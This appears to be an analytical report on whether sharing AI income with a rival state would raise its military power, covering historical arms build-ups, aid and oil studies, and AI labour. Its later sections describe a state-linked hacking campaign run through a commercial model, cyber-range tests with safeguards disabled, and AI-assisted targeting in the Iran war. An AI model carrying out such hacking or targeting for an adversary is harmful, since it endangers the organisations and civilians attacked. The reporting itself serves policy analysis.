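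Efficiency mattered as much as wealth on the eastern front. By late 1941 the Soviet Union had lost territory that held 63% of its coal and 58% of its capacity to make crude steel. Mearsheimer estimates that by 1942 Germany had more than three times the Soviet Union's economic might. That year Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks to Germany's 9,200, even though Germany spent a slightly larger share of its income on the war. Relative to its industry, the Soviet Union built about eight times as many tanks as Germany. The tank comparison overstates the Soviet advantage because Germany was also building submarines, and Mearsheimer's measure of economic might counts only steel, iron and energy. But the Soviet Union also outproduced Germany in most other weapons. Mearsheimer credits this success mainly to better organisation for mass production, and to a lesser extent to American aid.

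### Rich countries with small forces

West Germany, like Japan, became very rich after 1945 but did not become a great power again, though their histories differ. West Germany had no army for its first six years, then joined NATO in 1955 and started to build one. It hoped to have twelve divisions within a few years, but the twelfth came under NATO command only in 1965. By the 1970s it had nearly half a million troops, one of the largest forces in Western Europe, but no nuclear weapons of its own.

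Japan remained lightly armed for much longer. Its constitution renounces war, and in 1976 its cabinet limited defence spending to about 1% of national output. Japan was still spending 1% in 2014, when Russia spent 4.5%. Russia's economy was less than half the size of Japan's, but its defence budget was nearly twice as large.

Japan could have turned its wealth into military strength, since it made ships, electronics and precision machinery as well as almost anyone. It chose not to, and American protection made that choice much safer. Within a year of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Japan had decided to raise defence spending to 2% of output by 2027. Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces three days after the invasion, but its defence spending did not reach 2% of output until 2024, and the American F-35 fighters it ordered in December 2022 were due to start arriving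 in 2026.

Japan's decades of military restraint are somewhat reassuring, but they depended on conditions that would be hard to write into a deal about AI income. Japan had lost a war, had foreign troops on its soil and relied on the giver for its defence. A rival great power would accept none of these conditions for $200 billion a year.

### China since 1990

China is the closest recent parallel to the rival in our example. Its economy was worth less than half a trillion dollars in 1990 and more than $18 trillion in 2024, and its military budget has grown every year for three decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China spent $314 billion on its forces in 2024, about a third of what the United States spent. That was 1.7% of China's output, against 3.4% for the United States, so a large part of the gap comes from China's choice to spend a smaller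 share. Exchange rates also exaggerate the gap, because Chinese soldiers and shipyard workers are paid less.

Brooks and Wohlforth, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), argue that money alone would not soon make China a superpower, which they define as a state that can use many kinds of force anywhere in the world. They give three reasons why becoming a superpower takes longer than it used to. Unlike earlier rising powers, China started at a much lower technological level than the leading state. The American military lead was also larger than the leads those powers had to overcome. Finally, modern weapons are much harder to make and use, so economic capacity is harder to convert into military capacity.

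They also distinguish a state's annual military spending from its stock of ships, satellites, bases and experienced crews, which takes decades to accumulate. A government can add very little to this stock in a year or two, however much it spends. Over a generation, it can choose almost all of what it builds up, provided that the country has the resources. In 2012 the United States spent $78.6 billion on military research and development, while one estimate put China's figure at about $6 billion a year. Much of the American lead was therefore in weapons that did not exist yet.

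Copying used to help countries catch up in weapons technology faster. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a new kind of battleship, entered service in December 1906, and Germany's first equivalent followed in October 1909. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, contrast Germany's progress with China's struggle to build jet fighters as good as American ones. They reject the idea that a country far behind can catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research. Modern weapons have so many parts that must work together that drawings and stolen files are not enough. Much of the knowledge lies in the experience of large teams, which a spy can't copy. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), which draws on the same research, gives the example of jet engines. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine, and China had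 trouble making engines reliable enough even for its older models. Its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017 with Russian engines.

A country can avoid some of this difficulty by buying what it can't make. A 2019 response in The Diplomat to Gilli and Gilli points out that they say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers get advanced weapons. It adds that governments would not need export controls if technology were so hard to copy. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and foreign components. It says that China's own applied research was not yet good enough for modern weapons, apart from a few areas such as missiles.

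Later evidence favours China more. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* argues that China has caught up with the West and in places overtaken it, and cites the air battle between Pakistan and India in May 2025. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10 fighters had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-built Rafale. A single battle also depends on pilots, tactics and luck, so it doesn't show that Chinese aircraft are better overall, but it strongly suggests that China can make modern fighters and missiles that work in combat. China, which had no aircraft carriers before 2012, also commissioned its third, the *Fujian*, in November 2025. Gilli and Gilli may have been right that copying is slow but wrong about how long China would stay behind.

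Scholars also disagree about how much catching up a rival needs to do. A reply to Brooks and Wohlforth published by the Cato Institute argues that a leading power need not lead in technology, citing Austria-Hungary and Russia in 1914, but both collapsed within four years, which weakens the examples. Layne argues more convincingly that rising powers first try to dominate their own region. China could therefore threaten a neighbour while still decades away from matching American power worldwide, although Beckley thinks well-armed neighbours could stop it.

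### Drones from commercial parts

The war in Ukraine has shown that some modern weapons are easy to make in huge numbers. The most common are small drones that a pilot steers into a target using a video feed. Workshops assemble them from motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards made for hobbyists, mostly in China, and a basic one costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and well over a million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. By February 2026, both countries had made cheap drones a standard weapon and were planning to build more.

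Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2025 that drones of this kind caused 60% to 70% of the damage and destruction of Russian equipment. They also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, often because of jamming. Armies therefore need large numbers of them, trained pilots, and engineers who can keep changing the design. Russian units responded to the jamming by guiding drones through long, thin optical cables, and Ukrainian units copied this method within months.

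This is almost the reverse of what Gilli and Gilli describe. A small drone has few parts, civilian factories already make them, and losing one matters little, so makers can tolerate failures that would ground a fighter. But these drones can fly tens of kilometres at most. They help an army hold ground or wear down a neighbour, but they can't replace a navy or an air force. Both countries also depend on Chinese components, so China has some power over how many drones they can build.

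### How long conversion has taken

| Case | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones | 140,000 supplied in 2023 | 1.5 million in 2024 | 1 year |
| Ford's bomber plant | Ground broken, April 1941 | First complete bomber, autumn 1942 | About 1.5 years |
| German copy of the *Dreadnought* | British original in service, 1906 | German ship in service, 1909 | 3 years |
| American arms production | $1.5 billion in 1940 | $37.5 billion in 1943 | 3 years |
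| German F-35 fighters | Order, 2022 | First deliveries due, 2026 | About 4 years |
| Chinese J-20 fighter | First flight, 2011 | In service, 2017 | 6 years, after a long development |
| West German army | NATO membership, 1955 | Twelfth division, 1965 | 10 years |
| China's first aircraft carrier | Purchase of an unfinished hull, 1998 | In service, 2012 | 14 years |

The times start from different points, so they are only roughly comparable. They also leave out the wait before a government decides to arm, which has often been the longest part. The United States waited nearly fifty years after it became rich enough to be a great power, and Japan kept to its limit on military spending for more than forty years.

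Once a government decides to build up its military, the time it needs depends mostly on what it wants to build and what its civilian factories already make. A rival that wanted a fleet of aircraft carriers would need shipyards and trained crews, and the leader could watch it develop both for ten years before the fleet was ready. If the rival already made electronics, it could build a million small drones in about a year, possibly before the leader's second annual payment was due.

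## Does money received from outside end up in weapons?

Most of the countries described so far armed themselves with wealth they had produced at home, but the rival in the ministers' deal would get its $200 billion a year from another state. Nobody has paid a rival a share of AI income, but governments have received outside money in other forms, and economists have studied what happened to their military budgets. Foreign aid comes from another state and usually has conditions, while oil income has none. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest political match, because an adversary regained access to its money in return for limits on a dangerous technology.

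### How a hospital grant can pay for tanks

Suppose the rival's government planned to spend $150 billion of its own money on hospitals and $250 billion on its armed forces. The leader now pays it $200 billion that it may spend only on hospitals, and inspectors confirm that every dollar is spent there. Because money is fungible, the government can withdraw its own $150 billion from the hospitals. If it puts a quarter of that into the armed forces, their budget rises to $287.5 billion, and the inspectors find no violation.

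This kind of budget substitution has a limit, because a government can't withdraw money it was never going to spend. In the example, the last $50 billion has to go to hospitals. If the government had planned to spend only $20 billion on them, the same grant would have freed at most $20 billion. Collier (2005), in *Is Aid Oil?*, points out that some African governments had already stopped funding their development budgets themselves, so more development aid couldn't free any more money. A large grant for one narrow purpose may therefore free a smaller share of its value for other uses than a small one would, though cash has no such limit.

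Governments do replace some of their own spending with aid. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites an estimate by health economists at the University of Washington that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. At the top of that range, aid leaves less money for health than before. In Uganda the cut was $0.57 per dollar. *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (Kono and Montinola, 2013) notes that Uganda's military spending rose at the same time, though nobody could trace where the savings went.

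### What happened to military budgets

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler first concluded that aid did not end up in military budgets, but later changed their minds. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, used data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, averaged over five-year periods. They found that countries that received more aid did not spend more on their armed forces, once the comparison allowed for wars, neighbours, income and type of government. They attributed this to aid agencies, which often fail to control how a government divides its budget between schools and roads, but watch military spending closely because they fear being accused of funding an army. Collier (2006), in *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, suggested that donors might even be able to force military budgets down.

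That comparison could mislead, because aid and arms affect each other. A donor may cut aid to a government that is buying weapons, which would hide a leak. A war makes a country need more aid and more weapons at once, which would look like a leak even if there were none. Economists try to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much aid a country gets and affects its military spending only through that aid.

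Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, took this approach and found that aid raised military spending and fuelled regional arms races. Their instruments measured how close each recipient was to the five largest donors in distance, language, religion and votes at the United Nations. When aid rose by 1% of GDP, military spending rose by about 3.3% of its previous level. The average country in their earlier data spent 3.4% of GDP on its armed forces, so the increase comes to about 0.11% of GDP, or 11 cents per dollar of aid. They also claimed that aid had almost doubled military spending in Africa. The effect can be large where a country receives a lot of aid and spends little on its armed forces. If aid is worth 10% of GDP, 11 cents per dollar adds 1.1% of GDP to a military budget that might otherwise be 2%.

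Kono and Montinola expected the effect of aid on military spending to depend on the type of government. They reasoned that aid lets an autocrat restrict civil liberties, but he needs soldiers to enforce the restrictions, whereas an elected leader gains more by spending on voters. In data on 109 countries from 1960 to 2004, they found that aid raised military spending in autocracies and had no detectable effect in democracies. If their explanation is right, some of the diverted money is spent on controlling people at home and poses little threat to other states.

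Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubted the instruments in both studies. A country close to a powerful donor may expect protection and keep its army small, so closeness could affect military spending directly. This particular bias would make the leak of aid into military spending look smaller than it is. Their own instrument uses politics inside the donor countries. Coalitions of several parties tend to spend more, because each party wants money for its own projects, and some of the extra spending goes to aid. Regular recipients gain more from this increase than occasional ones. A change in the number of parties governing Belgium, for example, should have little effect on an African army except through aid.

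Across 124 recipient countries from 1975 to 2012, this method estimated that each dollar of aid raised military spending by 5 to 24 cents, but the result depended on Liberia. In 1994, during its first civil war, Liberia spent about 30% of its GDP on its military and received aid worth 27% of GDP. When Langlotz and Potrafke removed Liberia, they could no longer detect an effect across the whole sample. They still found an effect in countries that depended heavily on aid, and weaker signs of one in countries at war. They found no reliable difference between autocracies and democracies.

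| Study | Recipients and years | Extra military spending per dollar of aid |
|---|---|---|
| Collier and Hoeffler, 2002 | 161 countries, 1960–99 | None detected |
| Collier and Hoeffler, 2007 | 161 countries, 1960–99 | About 11 cents |
| Kono and Montinola | 109 countries, 1960–2004 | An increase in autocracies, none detected in democracies |
| Langlotz and Potrafke | 124 countries, 1975–2012 | 5 to 24 cents with Liberia, none detected without it |
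| Tian and Lopes da Silva | Low-income countries, 2008–17 | 9 cents, or 22 cents in years of conflict |

### Why the studies disagree

War explains part of the disagreement. Tian and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI studied 93 aid recipients and found that aid and military spending moved together only in the low-income group. The link was more than twice as strong in years of armed conflict. They measured a correlation, and a fairly weak one, so their 22-cent estimate may partly reflect wars that separately increased both aid and military spending. A study whose sample includes more countries at war will tend to estimate that a larger share of aid goes to the military.

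The effect on military spending also depends on who receives the money. Langlotz and Potrafke separated donors such as France, Germany and Japan, which tend to pay recipient governments directly, from donors such as the United States and Britain, which send more of their aid through charities and international organisations. Aid from the second group had no detectable effect on military spending. Each dollar from the first group raised it by 26 to 98 cents, even with Liberia excluded. That range is too wide to plan with, and the effect was no longer clear when they used the previous year's aid. But a share of AI income would almost certainly go to the rival's government, so this is the most worrying result for the defence minister.

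The lower estimates, of 9 or 11 cents of military spending per dollar of aid, can be explained without governments deliberately diverting aid to weapons. In the SIPRI data, low-income countries spent about 8% of their government budgets on their armed forces. A government that treated aid as its own money and kept its priorities would therefore spend roughly 8 cents of each aid dollar on its military.

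Money that reaches a military budget may still buy very little power. Collier and Hoeffler give the example of Nigeria, whose navy came to have more admirals than ships under military rule. They estimate that a dictatorship spends more on its forces than a full democracy facing the same threats, by about 2% of GDP, and attribute the difference to patronage. The autocrats Kono and Montinola studied might likewise be buying their officers' loyalty.

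### Oil income

A cash share of AI income would resemble oil revenue more than most aid. Aid often comes with advisers, audits and bidding rules. When Nigeria restored competitive bidding, which donors require for their own projects, the cost of government projects fell by around 40%. Collier found that African oil exporters spent about the same share of GDP as their neighbours but taxed their citizens less. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask where public money goes, so oil income gradually weakens the checks on a government.

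Some of this unchecked money goes to the armed forces. In *Oil Revenue Shocks and Government Spending Behavior in Iran* (2011), Mohammad Reza Farzanegan found that Iran's military and security spending responded clearly to changes in oil revenue, but its social spending did not. In *Oil and Conflict* (2013), Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui used the fact that luck helps determine which countries find oil when they drill. They found that discoveries raised military spending in countries that were not democracies. This supports Kono and Montinola's claim that the type of regime matters, at least for money that nobody supervises.

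Iran before its revolution shows how quickly a country can turn a windfall into weapons when a supplier is willing to sell them. Its oil revenue roughly quadrupled after the price rises of 1973 and 1974, and between 1972 and 1977 it ordered about $16 billion of American arms. In 1979 the shah fell, and a government hostile to the United States inherited the arsenal, including 79 F-14 fighters. An AI leader that signs a long agreement to share its AI income with a rival can't know who will govern that rival in ten years.

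Russia took longer to spend its oil income on weapons. From 2004 it put much of that income into a stabilisation fund and repaid foreign debts early. Its military spending stayed between 3% and 4% of output for most of the decade. The 2008 war with Georgia exposed how poor its equipment was, and the government planned to spend about 20 trillion roubles on weapons between 2011 and 2020. By 2016 military spending had passed 5% of output, even though the oil price had roughly halved since 2014. A study comparing each year's oil income with the next year's military budget would have missed most of this delayed increase.

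More weapons did not always make oil states more aggressive. In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan defined a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least a tenth of its GDP, and studied how often such states start military disputes. Only petrostates with revolutionary governments were unusually aggressive, starting far more disputes than other countries did.

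Colgan's explanation is that revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power, often ones who want to remake their region. Most leaders would hesitate to start a war they might lose, because rivals at home could use the defeat to remove them. Oil money lets a leader buy off or crush those rivals. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and stayed in office after both invasions failed. Saudi Arabia had more oil money and spent heavily on weapons, but it rarely used them abroad before intervening in Yemen in 2015. Income from AI could protect a leader from domestic rivals in the same way, even if none of it went to the armed forces.

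Oil income can also weaken a country in the long run. Collier reports that it has little immediate effect on growth but reduces it after about four years, whereas aid has generally raised growth in Africa. Unsupervised cash might therefore give the rival more weapons now but slow the growth of its economy, and so of its capacity to build more later. Well-supervised aid could leave the rival with fewer weapons now but a faster-growing economy, which would help the leader in the short term but might worry it in twenty years.

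### Growth, threat and military budgets

How a country's military spending changes as it grows richer gives another clue to how it would spend a payment. In the trade model of Garfinkel and colleagues, a richer country buys more arms but spends a smaller share of its income on them. The 2002 study by Collier and Hoeffler compared real countries and found that the share rose with income. Doubling income per person went with an extra 0.6% of GDP for the armed forces, which Collier and Hoeffler attribute to richer states being able to tax and borrow more. A payment from abroad would let a government spend more without having to tax anyone.

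Threats had larger effects. An international war added about 2.5% of GDP to a country's military spending, and a civil war added 1.8%. A country also spent about 0.6% of GDP more on its military for each extra 1% of GDP that its neighbours spent on theirs. If something pushes two neighbours to raise military spending at the same time, their responses to each other multiply the original increase by about 2.5. Sharing AI income with several rivals in one region could prompt such a simultaneous increase, even if each government spent little of its share on arms at first.

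Military budgets may be slow to fall once they have risen. In *What Goes Up, Must Come Down?* (2017), the political scientists Rosella Cappella Zielinski, Benjamin Fordham and Kaija Schilde found that growth and threat have asymmetric effects on military spending, with a growing economy raising it more readily than a shrinking one cuts it. Similarly, in Collier and Hoeffler's data, countries that had fought an international war since 1945 still spent about 1.3% of GDP more on their militaries than others, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Military spending did fall after the Cold War, but the drop appears in their figures only from 1995. If a leader stopped paying because its rival had begun to arm, the rival might keep its new forces and cut something else.

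### What Iran did with sanctions relief

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in January 2016 other countries lifted many of their sanctions. Iran regained access to money frozen in foreign banks and could sell its oil more freely.

The two sides of the American debate disagreed even about the amount. Donald Trump said Iran had received $150 billion. Jack Lew, the treasury secretary when the deal was signed, said Iran could use only a little over $50 billion, because it had already committed much of the rest or could not recover it. Iran's central bank put the figure at about $32 billion. Most of this money already belonged to Iran, so the deal returned funds rather than transferring American wealth.

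Supporters of the deal argued Iran would spend most of the money at home, where it had unmet needs of more than $500 billion. Critics expected the money to go to missiles and to armed groups such as Hezbollah. In 2018 Trump said Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40% since the deal. SIPRI's estimates at the time partly supported his claim, showing a 37% rise between 2014 and 2017, to $14.5 billion.

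That rise is worth about $4 billion a year. By 2017 Iran was exporting roughly a million more barrels of oil a day than under sanctions, which would have brought in around $20 billion a year. If the deal caused the whole rise in military spending, about a fifth of the extra oil income went to the armed forces. The deal's effect on the official budget was probably smaller, because Iran was also fighting in Syria and helping Iraq against Islamic State, and its spending had begun to rise before the sanctions ended. On these figures both sides were partly right, because most of the money went elsewhere but Iran could still afford a much larger military budget.

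The official budget also leaves out much of what worried Iran's neighbours. The US State Department estimated that Iran gave Hezbollah about $700 million a year, a sum that would be easy to hide in a national budget. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran's military spending fell in 2018 and 2019, according to SIPRI. But in September 2019 drones and missiles struck two Saudi oil facilities and briefly halted about half of the kingdom's oil production. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. If they were right, Iran became more dangerous to its neighbours while its military budget was shrinking.

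### From aid budgets to $200 billion a year

A reasonable first guess is that about 10 cents of each dollar from outside reaches the military budget when a government is at peace. The estimates for countries at war and for Iran are closer to 20 cents. The ministers' original example also implied 20 cents, since the rival's government took 80% of the payment and spent a quarter of that share on arms.

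For a rival the size of China, $200 billion would be about 1% of annual output. Relative to the recipient's size, this is much less than most poor countries get in aid, which averaged a quarter of government spending in the low-income countries that Tian and Lopes da Silva studied. If 10 cents of each dollar went to the military, the payment would add $20 billion, or about 6%, to a military budget of $314 billion. At 20 cents, it would add nearly 13%. Neither increase would transform the balance of power in a year, but over ten years the rival would spend an extra $200 billion to $400 billion on its forces.

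For a rival with a $500 billion economy, the same payment would equal 40% of output. Few countries have received anything like that. Afghanistan's aid averaged 118% of its government's spending between 2008 and 2017, but it was fighting a war with foreign troops on its soil. An average across ordinary aid recipients is very weak evidence of what a government would do if its income suddenly multiplied. It might run out of useful things to buy, or it might spend heavily on weapons, as the shah did.

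The aid record is also a limited guide because donors mostly pay countries that don't threaten them and that need the money enough to tolerate inspections. Even then, donors can misjudge the effect. *Buying Trouble* (2017), an article on aid and international rivalries, warns that aid given for a foreign policy goal may also encourage military behaviour that works against that goal. Elbadawi (2008) describes a stricter arrangement for countries recovering from war, in which the recipient caps its military spending, an international body such as the UN Peacebuilding Commission checks the figures, and outsiders help guarantee the country's security. A small state that has just ended a civil war might accept those terms, but a great power that regards the leader as its main threat would probably refuse to open its military accounts. It would also have more reason than most aid recipients to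 spend the money on arms.

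## Which kinds of power can AI labour produce almost at once?

A government that receives money from outside has to budget it, pay suppliers and usually train troops before the money becomes military force, which can take years. With AI labour, it can skip most of those steps. A data centre that summarises patient records in the morning can sort intercepted messages in the afternoon, because its operators can give the same model new instructions and files without converting a factory.

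Spies have already used a commercial model this way. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a report by the AI company Anthropic on a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model to run most of a hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic said only a few of the attempts succeeded.

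A rival could move AI labour soonest into hacking, intelligence analysis and military planning, because these tasks work mainly with information and need far less physical work than making weapons. An AI system may design a missile in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build and test it, which takes much longer.

### Breaking into networks

Hacking is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can build a simulated network and see whether a model gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest such network, on 1 December 2026. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from a security firm, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find.

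| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the safeguards that apply in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. A real company might notice an intruder well before 15 hours. But a state with its own copy of such a model could also switch off the safeguards, and any government could easily afford $168.

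Models have become better at hacking very quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's earlier tests, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra got into a much better protected network on every attempt. The institute also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the older rate.

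Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and its results differ for two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of the second skill, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

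The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

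Epoch AI's doubt about spending is not reassuring for the defence minister, because if a large budget lets an older model find many of the same flaws, a rival could use its share of AI income to pay for the search. However, Zero Energy suggests that having a recent model can matter more than paying for more attempts with an old one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the complete attack, while the next generation succeeded every time.

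A rival might get a hacking tool without asking for one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. A model good enough to maintain a hospital's software is therefore likely to be good at attacking such software too, unless the supplier restricts its use. The rival may also not need many trained hackers, since RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that AI can make up for a lack of skill.

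### Reading and guessing secrets

Intelligence agencies collect more messages, images and recordings than their staff can study. AI labour lets them read more of this material, and might let them work out things that nobody has intercepted. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by four OpenAI authors and based partly on interviews with senior security officials, discusses two kinds of secret.

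Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. An AI system that predicted behaviour well enough might guess much of that discussion from public information. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, worried in an interview that enemies could find American forces from patterns in how those forces operate.

Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, which anyone clever enough can rediscover. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, now the basis of secure internet traffic, and kept it secret, but outsiders rediscovered and published the idea years later. An AI system could work out a weapons secret in the same way, without stealing it. Pruet and colleagues treat whether AI can do this as an open question, and agencies that had managed it would be unlikely to say so.

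A leader would also struggle to detect this kind of conversion. Satellites can photograph a shipyard over the ten years it takes to build a fleet, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is processing insurance claims or intercepted calls. Pruet and colleagues warn that work inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe.

### Planning and targeting in the Iran war

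The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and manage targets. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

According to press reports, Maven was running Anthropic's Claude at the time. If so, a general model that businesses use for programming and office work was also used to fight a major war. How much Claude contributed is unclear. Nobody has published a comparison of the campaign with and without it, and other parts of Maven and years of American planning may explain most of the campaign's speed.

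The worst dispute concerns a strike on the first day that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

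If the old record caused the error, extra AI labour only helped staff reach a wrong target sooner. The American military seems to think that more AI can also prevent such errors. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, the command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

AI labour seems to have made American forces faster, but hitting more targets did not win the war. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

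The war also shows how much an army needs in place before a general model is useful. By 2026, the Pentagon had spent nine years connecting sensors, databases and commanders through Project Maven. A rival that had done none of this could load the same model in a day, but the model would have little to work on. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that an army's ability to absorb AI matters more than the technology.

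In planning, unlike targeting, small differences in computing power might suddenly become decisive. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" plans, which look good at first and go wrong only after several further decisions. Suppose one side's AI can reliably look six decisions ahead and the other's can look eight. A supply route that fails at the seventh decision would fool only the first side. Looking one decision further would be enough for that side to avoid the trap, but improving from four to six would not have helped. This argument is theoretical, and no public evidence from the Iran war tests it.

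### The same money buys more each year

A fixed dollar payment buys more AI labour each year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued and the rival spent $1 billion of its share each year on AI labour of a fixed quality, it would get 13 times as much work in the second year as in the first, and 169 times as much in the third. Some costs have fallen much faster. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

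Warships and missiles have not become cheaper nearly this fast. So even if a deal fixes the rival's share of income, the amount of power that share can buy may still change. If the ministers agreed on $200 billion a year because it seemed safe at today's prices, they would have to reconsider almost every year.

But the estimate describes the falling price of an old level of ability. The leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the savings on newer models. A rival with 169 times as much AI labour of 2026 quality might still fail to break into a network that the leader's 2028 models had secured. It would do better against targets whose defences had not improved, such as a poor neighbour's power company or a newspaper run by exiles. Cheaper AI labour may therefore endanger weak third parties before it endangers the leader.

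Open-weight models add to this problem. Anyone can download and run them, so their developers can't withdraw them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models had reached the hacking ability that the best closed models had four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. In 2025 the AI Security Institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute cautioned that the newer result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026. If they do, the rival would have free access to the capabilities that the leader had refused to sell.

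### Two measures of AI labour in a crisis

A state's total computing power is a poor guide to how much of this work it could do in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues propose two better measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing useful AI output of a given quality. They suggest measuring it in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is working.

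Suppose the rival's civilian data centres produce 1 billion tokens a second, and its government redirects a tenth of that to intelligence for one month. That gives it 100 million tokens a second. If its mobilisation latency is 3 days, it has 27 days of useful work:

100 million × 86,400 seconds × 27 days ≈ 233 trillion tokens

If studying one document closely and checking it against others takes 100,000 tokens, the rival could study about 2.3 billion documents. A human analyst who handled 20 a day would need nearly half a million working years to do the same. Civilians would lose little, because a tenth of one month's capacity is less than 1% of a year's. The government could also return all the diverted capacity to civilian work on the 31st day.

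Suppose the leader has twice the rival's civilian capacity and also redirects a tenth of it, but needs 24 days to get companies' permission, move secret files and give staff security clearance. By the end of the month it has had 6 days of useful work and produced about 104 trillion tokens, less than half the rival's total. It would not catch up until day 45. The rival would therefore have the advantage in a month-long crisis, though the leader's greater capacity would outweigh its delay in a long war.

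Nobody publishes either measure for any country, so this example uses invented figures. The example also assumes that the rival has billions of documents worth reading and that the model reads them well. In practice, an agency might run out of useful material within hours. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because models weren't capable enough or because nobody knew how to use so much of it. Models have since become far more capable, but finding good uses for them is still a problem.

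### Defenders have AI too

A rival's AI labour gives the rival power over the leader only if the leader's own AI labour doesn't offset it. In computer security, defenders have done well this year by some measures. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Epoch AI also cites a public report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (practice attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. By November, officials had seen no matching rise in attacks.

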